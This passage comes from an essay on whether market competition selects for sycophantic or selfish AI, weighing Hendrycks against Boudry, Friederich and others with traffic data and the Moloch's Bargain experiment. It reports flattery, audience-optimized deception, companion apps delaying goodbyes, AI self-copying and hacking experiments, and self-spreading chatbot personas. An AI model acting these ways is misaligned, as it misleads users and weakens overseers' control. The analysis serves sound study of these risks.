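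Zhang and colleagues explain the movement mostly by capability. In their estimates, an advantage of one standard deviation in benchmark performance multiplies a model's share by about fifteen. They did not measure any behavioral trait, but Parikh found that more capable models give in less, so customers who want capability may be moving toward firmer models without caring about firmness. This is only a plausible guess, because capability can correlate with both share and firmness even if share and firmness don't correlate with each other.

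Role-play may be an exception. A leading model's share of role-play tokens takes 29 weeks to halve, compared with nine weeks in programming. Role-play customers may care more about a model's character and less about benchmark scores, though the decline is also slow because new models take longer to become popular in role-play.

OpenRouter's shares would be poor weights for ordinary chatbot use. Its customers are mostly developers choosing a model for their software, so the person who chooses the model is often not the person it flatters. Half of OpenRouter's classified traffic is programming, and its data exclude the AI companies' own apps. Some use also switches models without a new decision, because developers can name a fallback model in advance (Fradkin, 2025, *Demand for LLMs*).

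The available figures for consumer chatbots are traffic estimates. According to data from the analytics firm Similarweb, reported in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's web traffic share dropped from 78% to 54% in one year*, Gemini gained most of the share that ChatGPT lost. If each product had behaved the same way all year, these shares and the website scores from Klem and Peters would be enough to roughly estimate how much of the change in chatbots as a group came from users' choices between them.

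| Chatbot | Share of web traffic a year earlier | Latest share | Sycophantic on its website | Sycophantic through the API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 77.6% | 53.7% | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Gemini | 7.3% | 26.7% | 57.4% | 47.1% |
| Claude | 1.4% | about 8% | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| DeepSeek | 6% | 4% | 60.5% | 68.3% |

With the four shares rescaled to add up to 100%, the average falls from 78% at the start of the year to 72% at the end. The selection part is therefore about −6 points with the website scores and about −5 with the API scores. The effect is much smaller with Parikh's second set of scenes. OpenAI's models folded in 38% of those conversations, Google's in 44% and Anthropic's in 7%, so the same shift in shares between the three companies lowers the average by only about one point.

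All three estimates suggest that people moved, if anything, toward less sycophantic products, but not that they moved for that reason. Gemini may have gained because its models improved or because Google can promote it through its other services. The selection part should also use the models that were available when the year began, but the website and API scores come from tests run in 2026, and Parikh's fold rates are averages over models from several years.

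The weights are the least certain part of the estimate. *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, from the OECD's AI group, counts unique visitors to three chatbot websites, so someone who visits ChatGPT fifty times a month has the same weight as someone who visits once. The research firm Graphite counts sessions and includes mobile apps. It estimates that ChatGPT still had more than 81% of sessions across six chatbots in September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026). If session shares hardly changed over the year, the selection part was close to zero, however much the products differ in sycophancy.

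## Do these cases support the argument that competition will breed harmful AI?

Both sides of the debate about AI evolution cite flattery. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, lists it with self-preservation and the pursuit of power among the traits that could help an AI system spread. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, treats it as a sign that people have thoroughly tamed their chatbots, which are obedient to the point of sycophancy. The three cases support much of Hendrycks's reasoning but give little support to the conclusion that selection will make the most influential AI systems selfish.

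### Hendrycks's premises

Hendrycks is mainly concerned with future agents, AI systems that carry out tasks and make decisions with little supervision. He argues they will meet Lewontin's three conditions. They will vary because companies, armies and individuals will want them for different jobs. Later agents will resemble earlier ones because developers customize existing models, reuse data and designs that worked, or train new systems to imitate old ones. And agents that are more accurate, cheaper or harder to do without will spread further.

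Hendrycks's next premise is that natural selection tends to favor selfish behavior, which he defines as behavior that spreads an individual's own information, often at the expense of others. For example, a lion that kills another male's cubs leaves more offspring of its own, so the tendency to kill cubs spreads even if the lion has no selfish intention. For AI, Hendrycks compares an agent ordered never to break the law with one ordered not to get caught. The second agent has every option the first has, and occasionally a profitable illegal one too, so companies that use this kind of agent will tend to do better, and their rivals will copy them.

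Animals sometimes evolve to help their relatives, or partners who will return the favor. Hendrycks doubts that either mechanism would protect people from AI systems that aren't their relatives and no longer need them.

The argument also depends on how strong the selection is, since developers could easily override a weak tendency. Hendrycks expects competition to make the selection strong, because companies that keep checking their agents' work will fall behind companies that stop. In his view, anyone who considers the effect negligible has to show that there will be few different AI systems and that they will adapt slowly and face little competition.

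His prediction about sycophancy held up. He made it two years before OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update, although Perez and colleagues had already measured the tendency in 2022. He explained that people who reward a model for being right in practice reward it for saying what they believe is right. That describes quite well how training on ratings can teach a model to repeat users' mistakes. But such training would have the same effect at a company without competitors, so sycophancy could have appeared even if every AI system had been equally likely to survive.

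### Breeding and blind selection

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may satisfy Lewontin's conditions, but they object that the argument uses "natural selection" in two senses. Its premises require only the minimal sense, in which some variants leave more copies than others because of their traits. Its conclusion requires blind selection, in which nobody with foresight decides which variants to copy. Dog breeding is selection only in the minimal sense. Dogs vary and inherit temperament, and breeders let only some reproduce, so all three conditions hold. Yet most breeds are meek and obedient, because breeders seldom breed dogs that bite people.

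Hendrycks anticipates this objection in an appendix. He writes that people who choose which AI to build mostly choose whatever keeps them competitive, so he sees little point in separating their choices from natural selection. This is a fair point about motives, since a manager might prefer a less flattering chatbot and still release the flattering one for fear of a rival. But competitive pressure on developers doesn't by itself determine how their chatbots will behave. A kennel that has to sell gentle dogs to stay in business will breed gentle dogs, and stiffer competition may make them gentler still. Whether competition produces harmful AI depends on what buyers, users and regulators reward.

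Boudry and Friederich use philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's concept of a Darwinian space to compare the many cases between breeding and blind selection. Each axis of the space measures one feature of an evolving population, such as how faithfully it copies traits or how much success depends on an individual's own characteristics. Textbook cases of evolution cluster in one corner. Empires lie further out because they grow and collapse but have no clear offspring. Most computer viruses also lie further out because they spread at different rates but don't mutate. Chatbots, too, lie some way from the corner.

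| Feature | Textbook case of evolution | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Accurate, with occasional errors | Exact for a copied file, loose for a successor |
| Lines of descent | One or two parents | Companies borrow from one another |
| New variants | Small, undirected mutations | Mostly changes that developers design |
| Reasons for success | Mainly an individual's own traits | Also advertising and default settings |
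| Selection | Blind | By raters, users and developers |

Boudry and Friederich consider the last row the most important. Even if every new variant arose by accident, a breeder who knew what a good dog was could still produce good dogs. The row above it matters too, because a chatbot that gains users through advertising will spread whether or not people like its manner. Among the cases, Chai's contest, in which outside developers can build on one another's winning models, is more Darwinian than OpenAI's choice among a few versions of GPT-4o.

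The usual test of whether an animal is domesticated is whether people control its reproduction. The chatbots in the three cases pass the equivalent test, but Boudry and Friederich point out that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe". Breeders have produced dangerous traits on purpose, as with fighting dogs, and by accident, as with potato varieties that turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again. Flattery is more like the poisonous potatoes, because a developer can control every release and still produce it unintentionally.

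### Would users punish flattery the way passengers punish crashes?

Aviation is Boudry and Friederich's best example of competition making a technology safer. Passengers care a great deal about safety, so airlines publish their safety records and investigate every accident. An airline that neglects safety risks damaging its reputation and possibly going out of business. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures, and the resulting settlements contributed to the company's bankruptcy.

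The airline example refutes the idea that competition always erodes safety, but flattery differs from a plane crash. A crash is public, everyone knows which airline was involved, and the harm is clearly distinct from what passengers are paying for. With flattery, the harmful part may be what the customer enjoys, and users are unlikely to punish a fault that they experience as a good quality. Some participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues called the flattering chatbot objective, and companion apps' most effective tactic for delaying a goodbye did not make people more inclined to quit.

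Cigarettes may be a closer comparison, and Boudry makes it himself. He argues that if companies breed AI for engagement, the harm comes from their desire for profit and not from blind evolution, just as it did when tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive. That is a reasonable account of who is responsible, but it also implies that a competitive market can keep producing something harmful for a long time even with people in charge.

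Boudry and Friederich credit both regulators and nervous passengers for aviation's safety. They admit that general-purpose AI is harder to regulate than an aircraft, because it can fail in many ways and engineers don't fully understand why a model behaves as it does. They still expect testing and regulation to expose AI systems to many different selection pressures, few of which would favor selfishness.

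In a plain-language version of the argument, Boudry points out that companies rush to retrain chatbots that encourage suicide or urge a journalist to leave his wife. OpenAI's quick withdrawal of its GPT-4o update fits this description, so a company does respond when a chatbot embarrasses it. But the version OpenAI went back to also flattered users, though more mildly. That flattery attracted much less attention and stayed for months.

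### Too many breeders?

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, think the comparison with domestication is too reassuring. Their paper *Evolvable AI* distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. They think AI is getting close to escaping its breeders' control, but they don't claim that it already has.

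One of their objections, which Boudry quotes, is that no single breeder is in charge. A company may select for docility, but platforms that use its model may select for engagement, and anyone can modify a model whose weights are public. Boudry replies that thousands of farmers and dog owners shaped crops and breeds without a central plan. He adds that having many different breeders makes it less likely that all AI will converge on one harmful type.

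This reply works only if the breeders want different things. Leaderboard voters, companion-app users and paid raters differ in many ways, but developers ask all of them to judge replies within seconds or minutes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found at least a slight preference for agreement in all three datasets they examined. If breeders share a weakness, their choices will push in the same direction no matter how many breeders there are.

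Müller and colleagues also argue that animal breeders selected for traits such as milk yield, which didn't make the animals harder to control, whereas AI developers select for intelligence. According to HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, they expect this to make AI systems more able and more likely to deceive people and escape control. Boudry answers that chess programs have far surpassed every grandmaster without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only move pieces, so it is a poor guide to systems that can write code and spend money. The evidence on sycophancy doesn't support the worry either, since Parikh found that more capable models gave in to insistent users less often. But this finding is about firmness, and a firm model could still be deceptive.

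The exchange continued in July. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that people can judge a complex AI system only by its behavior, so tests may miss rare catastrophic failures. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that breeders worked this way for thousands of years, choosing dogs by how they looked and behaved without knowing any genetics. They did, but the same method also produced poisonous potatoes. In simulations by Williams and colleagues, standard tests similarly missed a chatbot's harmful behavior toward a small group of users.

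No chatbot in the three cases spread by copying itself. Müller and colleagues do cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and others in which they broke into computers to do so. Such abilities could eventually let AI systems reproduce without human control, and both sides want to prevent that.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, accept the distinction between breeders and ecosystems but say that regulators can't use it without measurable thresholds. Chai's contest is an example of the problem, because two people could agree on every fact about it and still disagree about whether it is closer to breeding or to an ecosystem.

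### An experiment without a population

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) takes its title from an essay about competition that forces everyone to sacrifice something they value. Its experiment seems to show a direct link between competing for an audience and becoming less honest, which the three cases do not.

The researchers trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts based on real product descriptions, candidates' biographies and news articles. For each item, 20 simulated people compared two messages, gave their thoughts and chose the one they preferred. The model was then trained on the majority's choice. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's thoughts. GPT-4o mini played the audience, and the larger GPT-4o checked the messages for falsehoods and other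 harms.

In each task, the best of the trained versions won between 54.9% and 57.5% of its contests against the untrained one. The abstract reports these results as gains of 4.9% to 7.5% in votes, sales or engagement, but these figures are percentage points above an even split. El and Zou checked one case with real people, who chose the trained Llama's product descriptions in 56.2% of 925 comparisons.

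For sales and elections, the abstract also pairs the best gain with a rise in harm from a different training run. The table below pairs each gain with the harm from the same text-feedback run.

| Task and model | Contests won after training | Harm | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresenting the product | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresenting the product | 0.91% | 1.27% |
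| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |

In the largest case, disinformation nearly tripled, from 1.66% of posts to 4.79%. On the same task, Llama's posts won more contests while their disinformation fell by more than a quarter, so a model can become more engaging without inventing more facts. Harm increased in 18 of 20 comparisons across both models, both training methods and all five kinds of harm, but some of the increases are tiny. If Llama wrote one pitch for each of the 1,024 test products, its 14% rise in misrepresentation means about 27 misleading pitches instead of 23, which could easily be chance.

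When Qwen was trained on the sales task with the simpler method, its share of misleading pitches rose from 0.91% to 1.43%, but it won only 50.1% of contests. It therefore gained almost no advantage with the simulated buyers from the extra misleading pitches. Some of the harm may be a side effect of the training itself rather than something the model learned because it won over buyers.

El and Zou show that optimizing for an audience's approval can make a model less truthful, even when it is instructed to stay truthful. This resembles the way training on ratings produces flattery, except that the model learns to persuade rather than to please. But no population of models competed in the experiment. The contests during training decided which messages a model learned from, and no model lost users or became the basis for a new model because it had outsold a rival. The result therefore supports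 the product-optimization reading, though it also suggests what many companies might produce if they all trained their models this way.

### Nobody aimed at flattery

In *On the Origin of Species*, Darwin described what he called unconscious selection, a process between deliberate breeding and blind selection. He gives the example of a man who wants good pointers and breeds from his best dogs. The man has no thought of changing the breed, but over the generations it changes anyway. Darwin also mentions two flocks of Leicester sheep from the same stock. Their owners kept them pure for more than fifty years, and by the end the flocks looked like different varieties.

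Flattery fits this description better than the other two. OpenAI had a written policy against sycophancy but still launched a flattering GPT-4o, partly because users in a test had liked it. This could happen without anyone wanting flattery or losing control of the model.

These cases don't perfectly fit Darwin's idea of unconscious selection. Darwin's breeders worked over generations of animals, whereas much of GPT-4o's flattery probably arose during training, before anyone chose among finished versions. Meta tuned a version of Llama 4 for conversation, so the style that leaderboard voters liked may have been intentional. A developer can also select deliberately for a score while unconsciously selecting for whatever raises it. Chai may have done this when it deliberately trained its reward models to predict longer conversations. If that training also taught its characters to delay people's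 goodbyes, which nobody has shown, that part would be unconscious.

This matters for Boudry and Friederich's argument, which relies on selectors having at least some foresight. None of OpenAI's launch tests for its April 2025 update measured sycophancy, so they didn't provide that foresight. Noticing the problem may not be enough either, since OpenAI reportedly launched the update even though some staff had found it too eager to validate users.

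Unconscious selection also differs from what Hendrycks fears, because it can stop once people recognize it. OpenAI began to measure sycophancy and reported a reduction of about two thirds in its next main model. Conlon and Schwardmann found no upward trend in sycophancy across the industry after 2024. If blind selection for flattery were strong, developers should have found it much harder to reverse.

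### Why noticing may not be enough

Even a developer who recognizes the problem may hesitate to fix it if users would leave. *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, a 1950 paper by the economist Armen Alchian, explains how a market can select firms regardless of what their owners intend. Alchian argued that nobody can be sure of maximizing profit in an uncertain world, but firms that happen to make a profit survive, and others imitate them. He imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one road had gas stations. Someone who knew which road had them could predict where people would still be driving later, without knowing how the travelers had chosen their roads.

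On this view, product optimization can make individual chatbots flattering, while market selection makes flattering chatbots common. OpenAI, Meta and Chai each deliberately changed its product. If flattering products also earned more, the market would favor the companies that made them, whether they acted from greed, carelessness or a sincere belief that users were better off. Other companies would then imitate them.

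The argument applies to these cases only if developers that refuse to flatter lose users or money to competitors that do, and the size of the loss matters. Suppose a chatbot gains a million new users a month and loses 10% of its existing ones. Its user base settles at ten million, where gains and losses balance. If a rival gained users at the same rate but flattery reduced its monthly loss to 9%, it would settle at about 11.1 million. The company that refused to flatter would be 10% smaller, which most companies could survive. The loss would become dangerous if the rival used its extra revenue to build better models and drew further ahead.

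There is little evidence that companies lose even this much by refusing. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people expected to return more often to a flattering chatbot than to a critical one, so a company that made its chatbot much sterner might see it used less. But in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, flattery beyond the usual level gained nothing. The head of ChatGPT reportedly told staff that the company's safer model wasn't connecting with users. Yet the website versions of Gemini and Claude scored as less sycophantic than ChatGPT's, and both gained share of web traffic from ChatGPT. Capability and promotion may explain those gains, so they don't show that restraint attracts users, but they do make it hard to argue that restraint is a severe disadvantage in the market.

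A false belief that users demand flattery could still influence developers. If executives think they will lose customers by making their chatbots less flattering, they may never try it and never find out whether they were right. The market would correct the mistake only if flattery cost them money.

Profit is also a weaker filter for AI companies than it was for Alchian's firms, which had to make money to survive. Investors backed Character.AI before it had any revenue. It filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in October 2026 even though its users were highly engaged. As long as investors cover a company's losses, pleasing users helps it survive mainly by impressing investors.

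### From pleasing people to seeking power

Even if the market does favor flattery, Hendrycks's conclusion is about much more serious traits, and the economist Tyler Cowen has argued that buyers wouldn't select for those. In the 2023 Marginal Revolution post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, he asked Hendrycks to replace his verbal argument with a formal model, and to include in it that people will keep and recommend the AI systems that please them. He noted that few people look for ruthlessness when they hire an assistant, so it is unclear why they would look for it in an AI.

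Cowen returned to the subject in 2026, in Marginal Revolution's *Consumers vs. mates as a source of selection pressure*. He wrote that buyers push AI toward usefulness and sycophancy, and called these pressures relatively benign. His main exception was the military, which will pay for AI that is good at killing and follows orders. He thinks the danger there comes from the people who give the orders.

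Cowen was right that AI would evolve to please people, but he is too quick to call the result benign. A reply can please someone and still leave them less willing to apologize to a friend. His point about ruthlessness is stronger, because people reward flattery when they enjoy it, and few would enjoy a chatbot that refused to be switched off. Selection by customers offers some protection against traits they can see and dislike, but much less against traits they like or can't detect.

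Hendrycks defines selfishness so broadly that it is easy to overlook the difference between flattery and seeking power. He counts an AI system as selfish if it charms people into depending on it, pleads not to be turned off, or takes over a task and leaves people without jobs. By that standard, a companion character that begs its user to stay is already selfish. But he also says that selfishness doesn't necessarily involve seeking power, or even self-preservation. Evidence that the market rewards clinging characters therefore doesn't show that it rewards AI systems that try to take control.

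Attachment could connect these cases to the argument. Hendrycks suggests that an AI system might last longer if people relied on it so much that they were reluctant to shut it down. Users' protests kept GPT-4o available for about six more months, although the model had done nothing to arrange this. Selection could build on that effect only if models that inspired more attachment lasted longer than others and passed the trait on to their successors. OpenAI copied some of GPT-4o's warmth, but it also designed later safeguards to discourage the kind of relationship that had made people protest.

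A misleading reply can help a model spread, so Boudry goes too far in the other direction when he writes that nothing about a language model's future spread depends on how well it deceives anyone. A model can win a launch test or a contest on Chai because people mistake its flattery for good judgment, and developers may then build on it. But the cases lack a long series of such steps. Boudry and Friederich argue that a Darwinian account of deception would need many generations of AI systems, each slightly more selfish and dominant than the last, without developers effectively selecting against those traits. Sycophancy is a much milder trait, and even it has not increased steadily in newer chatbots.

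Some researchers expect AI systems to seek power even without selection pressure, because power is useful for almost any goal. Boudry objects in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that this argument depends on contested assumptions about how intelligence and motivation are connected. Ratings, leaderboard votes and session lengths can't settle that dispute. They also reveal little about agents that manage money or supervise other programs. Such an agent might do its job better with more access and fewer restrictions, and its owner might reward it for that.

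The best candidate for copying that no company planned is the spread of personas, the characters a chatbot adopts, rather than of whole models. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, Adele Lopez (2025) describes people whose chatbots, usually running on GPT-4o, had taken on mystical personas. Some of these people posted prompts, which Lopez calls seeds, meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chats. If some seeds worked better than others and people passed those on, the personas could meet Lewontin's conditions. Boudry and Friederich's framework allows for this, because they think ideas evolve fairly blindly when people copy them without much thought.

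These cases are weak evidence for the argument. Public posts can't show how often a seed worked, or whether personas spread further when their output included requests to share them. The personas' users may have been imitating one another. The personas also depend on chatbots whose models companies can retrain or retire.
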